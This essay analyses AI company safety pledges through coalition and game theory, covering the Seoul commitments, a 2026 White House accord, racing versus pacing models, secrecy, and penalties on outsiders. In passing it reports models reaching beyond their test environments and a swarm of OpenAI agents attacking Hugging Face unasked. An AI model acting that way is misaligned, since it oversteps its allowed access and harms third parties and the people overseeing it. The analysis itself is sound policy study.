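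Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, so about eight signatories had missed the deadline. Writing a framework takes little effort, and anyone can see whether a company has published one. Under the theory, a promise this light should have been easy to keep. But that prediction depends on the other signatories responding to a violation by abandoning their own restraint, and the Seoul commitments didn't call for any response.

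The number of published frameworks is a poor measure of depth, because several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published one before the summit. For these companies, the pledge could matter only if it led them to strengthen their frameworks or discouraged them from weakening them later.

### The White House Accord: fewer signatories, more organisation

The Accord's six signatories are all American companies. According to the Hindustan Times, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir attended the White House meeting without signing, as did the representatives of Microsoft and Amazon.

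The drop from twenty signatories to six does not show that stricter terms kept companies away, because Zuckerberg sent his draft to a handful of rivals, while the British and South Korean governments had sought signatories across the world. AMD and Palantir are also not frontier developers in the usual sense. Six is quite broad relative to the number of companies that train the most capable American models, but narrow relative to everyone who might build such a model, because no Chinese, European or Middle Eastern company signed.

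The text, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is about a page long. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its main clauses, which set out four layers of control. The September text gave no dates for these layers. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

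| What the Accord requires | What it leaves to the company | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways | How strict the controls are | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that someone fixes any problems | The team's size and powers | 31 December 2026 |
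| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Which auditor, and what it tests | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports | What the committee does about a bad report | "Aim to" hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord goes further than Seoul in one respect, because it requires companies to create particular bodies and outsiders can check whether those bodies exist. But none of its four layers obliges a company to delay or withhold a model, so it has no counterpart to Seoul's most demanding clause. A company must fix the problems its auditors find, but the text sets no deadline and does not bar the company from releasing the model in the meantime.

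The external audit is probably the Accord's most demanding commitment. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that frontier companies currently do much of their own testing, and that the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Financial auditing has the same weakness, but financial auditors work to accounting standards that their clients did not write. The Accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly and develop standards, so the audits' effectiveness depends heavily on those meetings.

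The rule against unintended hacking, by contrast, serves the companies' own interests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links it to incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models reached beyond their test environments. A company faces angry victims and worried customers after such an incident, so it would probably have tightened its controls without a pledge.

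Microsoft's behaviour is harder to explain. In early December 2026 it was among the companies behind the Dumfries House Principles, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, so it does not object to all joint pledges. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes these as ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British-American conference body, drafted after a meeting that King Charles had called. Microsoft may have found general principles easier to accept than an outside auditor and a board committee, as the theory would suggest, or it may just as well have disliked signing a document that a competitor had written. Because the two pledges also had different hosts, one company's choice between them cannot show which explanation is right.

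### A first step, or a certificate for what firms already did?

Supporters of a weak pledge often say that it is a base to build on. Environmental framework conventions offer some precedent, since protocols with actual cuts often followed them. Finus's examples include the Vienna Convention, which preceded the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases. The Accord seems to anticipate something similar, saying that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and the December meeting added dates within about two months. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the Accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard and calls it in many ways a positive step.

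In the model, the members cannot deepen the pledge simply by deciding to, because its modest terms keep them in. At w = 0.4, each of the six firms is only just willing to stay. If they raise w to 0.5, the largest stable coalition falls to five, the total drops from 48 to 40, and the firm that leaves is better off than before. A penalty on outsiders would help, as would a law that removed the option of staying out. Lowering the cost of restraint would not help, just as it did not in the original model.

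The Magdeburg experiment supports the same conclusion. When all ten players had to take part in setting the minimum, average contributions rose from 16.8 in the first five rounds to 27.5 in the last five. When players could stay out, average contributions fell from 16.3 to 13.4 over the same rounds, and the average coalition shrank from 5.3 members to 4.8.

*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, suggests that as an agreement gains members, its ability to promote further cooperation may decline, and looks for this effect in trade bodies that decide by consensus. If the Accord's signatories also set their standards by consensus, the least willing company could block any standard stricter than it would accept. Adding Microsoft and Amazon might then make stricter standards harder to agree on, but leaving them out would give the signatories two large rivals with no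 obligation to follow the standards.

The less charitable view is that a shallow pledge only certifies what companies already do. That can still be useful, because customers can see which companies take basic precautions, and those companies would find it more embarrassing to drop them. But the pledge could also do harm if legislators took it as proof that the industry had solved the problem. The Accord's signatories have some interest in legislators believing this, though they have formally accepted that legislation may follow.

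The minimum standards due in January 2027 offer one early test of the two views. If the company with the weakest controls in September could meet the standards without changing anything, they certify existing practice. If at least one signatory has to hire people, pay for tests it had avoided or rebuild its training systems, the pledge has some depth, at least for that company. This comparison requires a record of what each company did before it signed. Outsiders can assemble only part of that record, from published safety frameworks and the reports that companies release with their models.

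Microsoft and Amazon provide a rough comparison group. If they appoint external auditors and board committees at about the same time as the signatories, customer pressure or the summer's incidents probably explain the change better than the Accord does. However, the Accord may also influence non-signatories, because they may copy the signatories to avoid looking careless.

We would learn more about whether companies are building on the pledge from revisions to their safety frameworks than from the number of frameworks. A company is building on the pledge if it lowers its thresholds as it learns about new dangers, but not if it raises them shortly before one of its own models would cross them, unless it can show that the old threshold was mistaken. The strongest evidence would be a company that held back a profitable model because its auditor objected, while a rival was ready to release a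 similar one. A company might do this without any pledge, so it would also matter whether the other signatories had promised to wait and kept that promise.

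## How far do AI companies fit a theory made for countries?

The prediction that demanding agreements attract few members comes from models of countries that share an atmosphere. There are few AI companies, which makes a joint pledge easier than the theory suggests, but their secrecy and competition for customers make it harder.

### Few firms, and unequal ones

Three signatories would be a tiny share of the world's countries but could be half or more of the frontier developers. With the payoffs from the six-firm example, a coalition of three achieves 32% of the possible gain when there are six firms, 45% when there are five and 67% when there are four. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the frontier and others will struggle to catch up. If so, an agreement between those two might be enough for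 a while. But slowing the leaders would make them easier to catch, so the pledge could increase the number of firms that need to join.

Having few companies should also help with compliance. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, argues that when there are few laboratories, violations are easier to see and each laboratory has more reason to comply because it will almost certainly deal with the others again. He adds that having few laboratories does not remove the cost of negotiating and verifying each deal.

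The example assumes six identical firms, but real firms differ. Restraint by the firm with the best model probably lowers the risk more than restraint by the firm in sixth place, so a pledge signed by the three leading firms could achieve much more than the example suggests, and one signed by the three trailing firms could achieve much less. The trailing firms also have a particular reason not to sign, because they can catch up while the leaders hold back.

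### Winning customers by staying out

Like a country outside a climate treaty, a firm outside an AI pledge benefits from lower risk, but the firm can also sell to customers who are waiting for the signatories' products.

Suppose, for example, that each outsider in the six-firm example gains an extra s for every unit of restraint by the signatories. If each of the m signatories still holds back by m−1, their total restraint is m(m−1), and an outsider gets (1+s)·m(m−1). A signatory still gets (m−1)²/2, ignoring for now the sales it loses.

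With three signatories, each gets 2. If one leaves, the other two hold back by 1 each, and the leaver gets 2(1+s). Staying and leaving were equally good when s was zero, so for any s above zero the third signatory leaves. The other two stay, because if either left, the other would stop holding back and there would be no waiting customers to win. In general, signatories stay if

m ≤ 2 + 1/(1+2s),

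which falls from 3 towards 2 as s grows.

The drop from three to two depends on the tie in the original example, so the exact number means little. But rivalry also damages the broad, modest pledges that looked more promising. Without rivalry, all six firms sign if they give each other's interests a weight of w = 0.4. With s = 0.1, they have to lower w to 0.24, and each firm then holds back by 1.2 instead of 2. Once s reaches 0.25, even a pledge with the weakest terms cannot keep all six firms in.

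The signatories' lost sales weaken the agreement further. Suppose the outsiders' extra income comes entirely from the signatories. With two signatories, the four outsiders collect a total of 8s, so each signatory loses 4s. Each signatory's payoff was only 0.5 before this loss, so the pair breaks up if s is more than 1/8.

Outsiders may lose business when others are careful, which would make s negative. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes something like this. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread through competition. His main example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is recruitment. When candidates tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he writes, those companies become much more interested in it. At s = −0.25, a fourth firm would be willing to stay in the coalition. But Amodei has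 an obvious interest in this account, and people who want to work at Anthropic may care more about safety than its customers do.

### When a company's own accident hurts it

A faulty model can harm the company that made it, through lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation. This harm doesn't change the number of signatories in Harstad's formula, which leaves out any restraint that a party would exercise for its own sake. If companies bear more of the harm they cause, they will all be more careful whether or not they sign, so the pledge needs to add less restraint.

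A company can also lose only so much. A disaster that would bankrupt it ten times over deters it no more than one that would bankrupt it once, and other people bear the losses it cannot pay.

If one company's disaster could put all of them out of business, each company's survival depends on its rivals' caution, and how those rivals respond to a slowdown matters much more.

### Two firms and a shared disaster

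In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms in this situation would slow down without a government making them. Earlier models, such as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016), showed how the wish to finish first could lead developers to neglect safety, but each developer made only one decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms can watch each other and change course at any time.

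Each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing. Its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the chance of such a disaster per unit of time, and it can rise as the leading firm moves further above the threshold.

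Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at a rate α for each unit of its own progress and shrinks at a rate β for each unit of its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose both are exactly at the threshold. They can pace, which means moving forward at speed g and never taking any risk. With a discount rate of r, this is worth

1/(r − g(α−β))

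to each firm per unit of its current profit. If both race instead, their profits grow faster but they face the hazard, λ. When λ is constant, racing is worth

1/(r − (α−β) + λ).

Pacing is at least as good as racing if λ ≥ (1−g)(α−β). When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

Suppose a firm's rival will race regardless, and the firm is slightly ahead and at the threshold. If the firm paces for a moment, it avoids the hazard but gives up 1−g of progress per unit of time, which lowers its profit growth by α(1−g). So it keeps racing unless λ is greater than α(1−g).

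These two comparisons produce three regions. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies that neither firm wants to change on its own.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| From (1−g)(α−β) to (1−g)α | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1−g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

In the lowest region, a firm at the threshold can get at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does. A promise to pace therefore fails even if both firms trust each other completely.

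In the middle region, the outcome depends on what the firms expect. Suppose that, in Fudenberg and Koh's example with a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, one firm is at the threshold and leads by 0.1. If both race, the leader gets 0.345 per unit of its current profit. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and both then pace, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give it about 0.370. If the rival keeps racing after catching up, the leader has to race again and gets only 0.340. It should slow down only if it expects the rival to stop racing once they are level.

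This differs from the two-firm case at the start, where each firm did better by releasing early whatever its rival did. Here each firm wants to pace if the other will. A pledge could work without a penalty if it convinced each firm that the other would pace.

Greater danger doesn't change the number of signatories in Harstad's formula, but here it makes pacing more likely, because a disaster would destroy the firm's own profits. Patience and faster progress on safety also make pacing more likely.

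But pacing may be impossible if the firms start too late. When both are far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up would mean growing slowly for a long time while still exposed to disaster, so they keep racing. Amodei (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of timing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. The views differ because the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model rises at a constant speed. If more capable models make safety research faster, as Amodei believes, some delay before slowing down could be worthwhile.

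### Models that rivals cannot see

Observers can estimate a country's carbon emissions from the fuel it burns. An AI company's progress is harder to see, because it may train and use a model internally for months before releasing it.

Outsiders would need an elaborate system to verify restraint from the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose oversight of chip factories, a register of chips and data centres, and detailed laboratory tests on a small sample of devices. If inspectors tested one device in a thousand, someone who slipped in 1,000 tampered chips would have about a 37% chance of escaping detection by those tests.

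Fudenberg and Koh model secrecy as a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for the whole lag before its rival notices. By then it leads by L(1−g), and the rival cannot catch up because both have the same top speed. Pacing fails at any lag in the lowest region and survives at any lag in the highest. In the middle region, if the hazard never gets high enough to make racing unattractive, pacing survives only when the lag is short enough.

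The firms can tolerate less secrecy when the danger is lower. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a lag of about 0.61 time units. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. So even firms that would both prefer to pace may be unable to if the danger is moderate and they cannot see each other's internal models. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a firm can benefit from committing to reveal its progress, for example by giving outside evaluators access.

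### What a third firm would change

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it does not cover what happens when some firms agree to pace and another stays out. In the six-firm example, every signatory's restraint does some good whatever the others do, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model the risk depends only on the most capable firm. If two firms paced at the threshold and a third raced past them, the danger would return, and the two would have gained only the time the third needed to catch up.

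The third firm would also suffer in a disaster, so it might stop at the threshold too. It would have used the others' restraint to catch up, but the agreement could then continue with all three. The greater threat is a firm that is less patient than the others, perhaps because it is running out of money, or one that earns more from each advance. Such a firm might race when the other two would pace themselves. Broad participation therefore matters more than in the six-firm example, and one determined outsider could do more damage than several reluctant ones.

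Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but treating each country as one player assumes that its companies act together. Firms in their model also cannot speed up safety research, which is much of what Amodei hopes to do with the extra time.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It revised this commitment in a February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a list of complaints included in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin describes the change as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

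A company that expected its rivals to race would make this change in either kind of model. The exception for a company with a large lead is harder to explain. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead would rather race forever than wait for its rival to catch up, because it has more to give up. Their model includes no special reward for being first. Anthropic, by contrast, treated a lead as room to pause, which makes sense if it mainly wanted to avoid falling behind.

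In September, Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", citing AI's growing role in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists with access similar to an employee's, who would check whether the company followed its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. Limits on the pace of development would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, and later with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought some of this would need government support for legal reasons, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines the antitrust concerns.

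Offering transparency unilaterally and restraint jointly with other firms is roughly what a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region should do. But they wrote their paper in response to Amodei's essay, so the match is not a successful prediction.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call and said his company would also adopt embedded evaluators. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might prevent some misuse, but it would lengthen the lag between internal and deployed models, which makes pacing harder to sustain. It also would not prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the agents were still under evaluation.

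Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Agreement in principle is weak evidence of commitment anyway, since a free rider would also like its rivals to slow down. OpenAI's promise on evaluators is better evidence, because letting outsiders in makes cheating harder and requires a company to give something up, though far less than delaying a model would. The companies have also not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

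Amodei's call may also have a self-interested explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that slowed every company equally would protect its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, by contrast, the leader lets its rival catch up. Knowing whether Anthropic would accept a limit that applied to the leader first would therefore help test this explanation.

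Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027, Lotz (2026) reported at the end of November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* put the delay at six weeks or more and noted that Anthropic had told investors about it in October. It objected that outsiders never saw the original November start date and will not see when training begins. Anthropic delayed the work partly to protect the model's weights from theft, which it might have done for its own sake.

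The delay also does not mean Anthropic was slowing down overall. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

OpenAI took a step towards making such claims easier to check. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, it published figures showing how the perplexity of its pre-trained models had improved, and proposed this as a measure of pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If rivals published comparable figures, each could see more of the others' progress, but someone would have to verify the numbers, and they would exclude improvements made later in training.

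The models differ most clearly in how a rival should respond when another firm slows down. A free rider would use the time to win customers, while a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region might slow down too if it believed the restraint would last. Anthropic's delay is a poor test of this difference, because a rival that doubted the delay would last had good reason to keep racing under either model.

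## How can penalties on outsiders enlarge a coalition?

When a firm leaves the pledge in the six-firm example, the remaining signatories hold back less. This hurts the leaver, but at full depth the loss is only enough to keep three firms in. Linkage adds a further penalty by making cooperation on one matter, such as trade or supply, conditional on cooperation on another. A country that refuses to cut its emissions might face a tariff on its exports, and an AI company that refuses to test its models might lose a supplier. In *Climate Clubs*, the economist Nordhaus (2015) describes such penalties as external because they come from a relationship that has nothing to do with the shared problem.

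### How large does the penalty have to be?

Suppose m firms have signed at full depth, so each holds back by m−1. A signatory gets (m−1)²/2, and a firm that leaves gets (m−1)(m−2). Its gain from leaving is therefore

(m−1)(m−2) − (m−1)²/2 = (m−1)(m−3)/2.

If only one firm leaves the pledge, it gains nothing when the pledge had three members, 1.5 when it had four, 4 when it had five and 7.5 when it had six. A penalty equal to that gain makes staying at least as good as leaving. With six members the penalty is large, since each firm gets only 12.5 from the pledge.

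Weaker terms need a smaller penalty. If each signatory holds back by x, a leaver saves x²/2 in costs but loses x from the others' response, however many firms have signed. The penalty therefore has to be x²/2 − x. The table shows what different penalties can achieve, either by holding all six firms to modest terms or fewer firms to full depth. It leaves out the penalties any remaining outsiders would pay.

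| Penalty on a leaver | Restraint by each signatory | Total if all six sign on these terms | Total for a coalition at full depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 48 | 24 (three firms) |
| 1.5 | 3 | 63 | 42 (four firms) |
| 4 | 4 | 72 | 60 (five firms) |
| 7.5 | 5 | 75 | 75 (six firms) |

With a penalty of 4, the six firms can get 72 of the possible 75. Getting the last 3 would take a penalty nearly twice as large. So a broad pledge somewhat short of full depth makes better use of a limited power to penalize.

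Rivalry for customers raises the penalty needed to hold all six at full depth. If an outsider gains an extra 0.25 for each unit of the signatories' restraint, as in one of the cases in the previous section, the penalty rises from 7.5 to 12.5.

If a government imposed a penalty of 7.5 on every outsider, each firm would do at least as well by signing, whatever the others did. But if the signatories have to impose the penalty themselves, a pledge with only one or two members may be too small to hurt any outsider.

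### A threat that nobody has to carry out

In Barrett's model in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997), a credible threat to restrict trade with outsiders can sustain full cooperation. But the treaty may also need a minimum participation clause, under which it binds nobody until enough parties have joined.

If countries that sign a treaty stop trading with those that don't, two signatories would mostly isolate themselves, while a treaty signed by all but two countries would isolate the two outsiders. The tipping point is somewhere in between, at the number of signatories beyond which every remaining outsider does better by joining. If the treaty takes effect only once that many countries have signed, a country can safely sign early, because it has no obligations unless enough others sign, and if they do, the rest follow.

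When the threat of trade sanctions on outsiders works, everyone joins and trade continues as before. As Barrett observes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, countries never need to impose a sanction that works well. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives an example. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization found that they broke its rules. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, such as citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in presidential elections. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. The dispute was about compliance rather than joining, since both sides were already members, but it shows how a threat can work without anyone carrying it out.

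Penalties are hard to study because a threat that nobody carried out may have persuaded everyone to join, or it may have had no effect.

A minimum participation clause can also be used without a penalty on outsiders. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice let countries choose the threshold before deciding whether to join. They found that countries would choose a binding threshold even though it limits their freedom to free ride, and that a partial coalition would form. But without a penalty, if one party refused to sign, the others would be tempted to drop the clause and go ahead.

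The Kyoto Protocol had a minimum participation clause but no trade penalty. Barrett thinks the clause did little to change countries' behaviour. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests and land as a condition of joining. A minimum participation clause may therefore give parties that have not yet joined the bargaining power to weaken the terms.

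### The climate club

Nordhaus estimated how large a trade penalty would have to be to make a climate agreement work. In his "climate club", each member keeps its domestic price for emitting carbon dioxide at or above an agreed level, for example through a tax. Members also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. His model divides the world into 15 countries and regions, each of which joins only if that serves its interests. He tried 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff.

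| Carbon price per ton | What the model found |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | Tariffs of about 2 to 3% bring in everyone |
| $50 | A tariff of 5% secures over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | Even a tariff of 10% does not bring in everyone |

Without a tariff, no region joined at any of these prices.

His example of the United States shows how a tariff changes the incentive to join. Suppose the carbon price is $25 and the other high-income countries have joined. With no tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club. With a 4% tariff, it is $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Avoiding the other members' tariffs accounts for $15.6 billion of the change, which alone would be enough to make joining worthwhile. The other $36.7 billion comes from charging tariffs to countries still outside, and this income would disappear if everyone joined.

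A tariff can benefit a large importing country because, by buying less, the country can push down the price foreign sellers receive. Nordhaus stresses this advantage because most sanctions hurt both sides. Few penalties on AI companies would benefit those who impose them in this way.

The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because cutting emissions becomes much more expensive as the price rises, while the harm from a given tariff stays the same. Most countries then prefer to pay the tariff, and with so few members left to charge it, staying out becomes even cheaper. At mid-range tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower global average carbon price than a $50 target.

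Nordhaus also considered a tariff based on the carbon emitted in making each imported good. This would do little to persuade countries to join, because much of a country's emissions come from producing things it doesn't export. For example, the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a carbon tariff would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. A uniform tariff applies to all of a country's exports, regardless of where its emissions come from. The equivalent for an AI pledge would be a penalty that affected a company's whole business, even if the pledge covered only its most dangerous models.

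All these results assume that non-members don't retaliate. Nordhaus proposes changing international trade law to forbid retaliation. In his lecture slides, *Coercive Trade Agreements for Climate Change*, Barrett calls it implausible that countries could commit themselves in this way.

### Four possible games

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, used a simpler model to find out when linkage works. Each of N identical parties either contributes to a public good or does not. Contributing costs a party α and gives every party, including itself, a benefit of β. A party therefore gains α − β by free riding.

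Each party also trades with every other. What it gets from one trading partner depends on whether either of them imposes a penalty, such as a tariff:

- a if it penalizes the partner and the partner does not respond;
- b if neither penalizes the other;
- c if each penalizes the other;
- d if the partner penalizes it and it does not respond.

These run from best to worst, so a > b > c > d. Members of the linked agreement contribute, trade freely with one another and penalize everyone else.

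Suppose first that outsiders cannot retaliate. The outcome then depends on how the gain from free riding compares with two amounts: the (a−b)(N−1) that a sole member gains by penalizing all the others, and the (b−d)(N−1) that a sole outsider loses when all the others penalize it.

| Game | Gain from free riding | Who joins |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma | Larger than both amounts | Nobody |
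| Chicken | Smaller than the lone member's gain, larger than the lone outsider's loss | Some parties |
| Coordination | Larger than the lone member's gain, smaller than the lone outsider's loss | Everybody or nobody |
| Cooperation | Smaller than both amounts | Everybody |

In chicken, the early members profit from penalizing many outsiders, but this income shrinks as more parties join, so the last few stay out. In coordination, joining pays only if enough others have joined. If k is the number of other signatories, the tipping point is

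k = [(α−β) − (a−b)(N−1)] / [(b−d) − (a−b)].

Take six firms with α = 5, β = 2, a = 2.2, b = 2 and d = 1. (These payoffs are separate from those of the six-firm example, because here a firm either contributes or doesn't.) Free riding gains a firm 3. A lone member would gain 0.2 × 5 = 1 from its penalties, and a lone outsider would lose 1 × 5 = 5. Since 3 lies between 1 and 5, this is a coordination game, and its tipping point is

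(3 − 1) / (1 − 0.2) = 2.5 other signatories.

| Other signatories | Payoff from signing | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 15 |
| 2 | 16.6 | 17 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 18 |
| 5 | 22 | 20 |

A firm stays out if two others have signed and joins if three have. Each firm gets 22 if all six sign and 15 if none do, but the firms can get stuck with none signing. A clause making the agreement binding once three firms have signed would solve this, because the other three would then want to join.

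If outsiders can retaliate, members lose more and outsiders lose less. Only two of the four games remain possible, the prisoners' dilemma and coordination. The tipping point in the coordination game is now

k = (N−1)/2 + (α−β) / [2(b−c)],

which is always more than half of the other parties. If c is 1.2 in the example, the tipping point rises to about 4.4, so a firm signs only if all five others do. If c is 1.5, meaning that mutual penalties hurt less, there is no tipping point and nobody signs. Outsiders that can hit back cheaply can therefore defeat a linked agreement that would otherwise have brought in everyone.

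### Linking alone and linking together

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the version with retaliation on 600 students at two German universities. The students played in groups of five, and each handed in a red card to contribute or a black card to free ride. The instructions never mentioned trade or public goods. Every group began with five rounds of the unlinked game, in which free riding always paid better. It then voted four times on whether to play the linked or the unlinked game, and played five more rounds after each vote.

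Both α and β were the same as in the example above, and c was zero. In half of the groups, undisturbed trade with each partner was worth 3, so the tipping point was 2.5 other players. In the other half it was worth 1, which raised the tipping point to 3.5.

Under the unilateral rule, a single vote switched the whole group to the linked game, and everyone could then play either card. Under the multilateral rule, the group switched only if three players voted for it, or four where trade was worth less. Those who voted for it then had to contribute for the next five rounds. Twenty groups played under each combination of rule and trade value. The table shows how many of them chose the linked game and how those groups did.

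| Trade value and rule | Groups that linked after the first vote | Their contributions and average payoff | Groups that linked after the last vote | Their contributions and average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, unilateral | 80% | 85%, 18.9 | 80% | 94%, 21.7 |
| High, multilateral | 50% | 98%, 21.4 | 95% | 99%, 21.6 |
| Low, unilateral | 100% | 58%, 10.8 | 75% | 72%, 12.4 |
| Low, multilateral | 40% | 100%, 14.0 | 75% | 100%, 14.0 |

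Groups were quicker to link when one player could decide for everyone, but they often failed to coordinate afterwards. Where trade was worth less, they earned an average of 10.8 tokens a round after the first vote, slightly less than the 11.3 they had earned before linking. In 15 of 18 cases, a unilateral group that failed to coordinate failed again or gave up on linkage.

Multilateral groups were slower to try linkage but nearly always succeeded when they did. Including groups that never linked, multilateral groups earned more than unilateral groups when trade was worth less. When trade was worth more, earnings did not differ significantly, because the multilateral groups' slow start offset their better coordination.

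*Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), the published version of the study, concludes that success required both a majority and a commitment by that majority to contribute. Another 40 groups needed the same majority to link, but the players who voted for it made no commitment to contribute, and these groups did no better than the unilateral groups. Players seem to have needed assurance that enough others would contribute.

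In the experiment, the software enforced this commitment. Real signatories can break their promises, so without enforcement they may behave more like the groups that voted without committing themselves. The students also knew every payoff exactly, whereas AI companies would have to guess how much a penalty would hurt and whether their rivals would retaliate.

### Why penalties can fail

In the climate club, members benefit from charging outsiders a tariff. More often, punishing an outsider hurts the members too, so their threat to do it may not be believable. Barrett points out that this problem grows with the size of the penalty, so threats are least believable where the temptation to free ride is greatest.

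Suppose one firm leaves the full-depth pledge of six. Each remaining firm's payoff falls from 12.5 to 8, so bringing the leaver back is worth 4.5 to each of them, or 22.5 in total. If the penalty costs 6 to impose, no firm will pay for it alone. All five would gain by splitting the cost, but each would rather let the others pay, so firms have an incentive to free ride on enforcement too.

Competition with outsiders can make a threat of trade sanctions more credible, because the sanctions help to stop a polluting industry from moving to countries outside the treaty. Barrett regards this as the main reason the Montreal Protocol's threat against countries outside the agreement on ozone-depleting gases was credible. For AI companies, losing customers to outsiders makes a pledge harder to sustain, but it also gives signatories a commercial reason to shut outsiders out.

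A large enough penalty will persuade companies to join a pledge whether or not the pledge makes anyone safer, so established firms could use one to exclude new competitors. Barrett considers it unacceptable to punish countries that have no interest in solving the problem, as opposed to those that benefit and leave the cost to others. Exempting any company that meets the pledge's standard, even if it hasn't signed, would avoid punishing companies that merely dislike the pledge.

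*Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) examined whether signatories could bring every country into an agreement by threatening to embargo free riders. The model has two groups of countries, which differ in their demand for fuel and in how much climate change harms them. The embargo can be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending partly on how much the groups differ. In some cases the threat would stabilize an otherwise unstable global agreement if countries believed it, but members would have no reason to carry it out. Payments between members can sometimes make the threat credible.

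Penalties can also backfire if outsiders retaliate. The research library Altiorem summarizes a modelling report that found retaliatory tariffs could cancel out a climate coalition's gains. The report also found that coalitions were unlikely to last without the United States and Europe, whose large imports made the tariffs effective.

### Paying members instead

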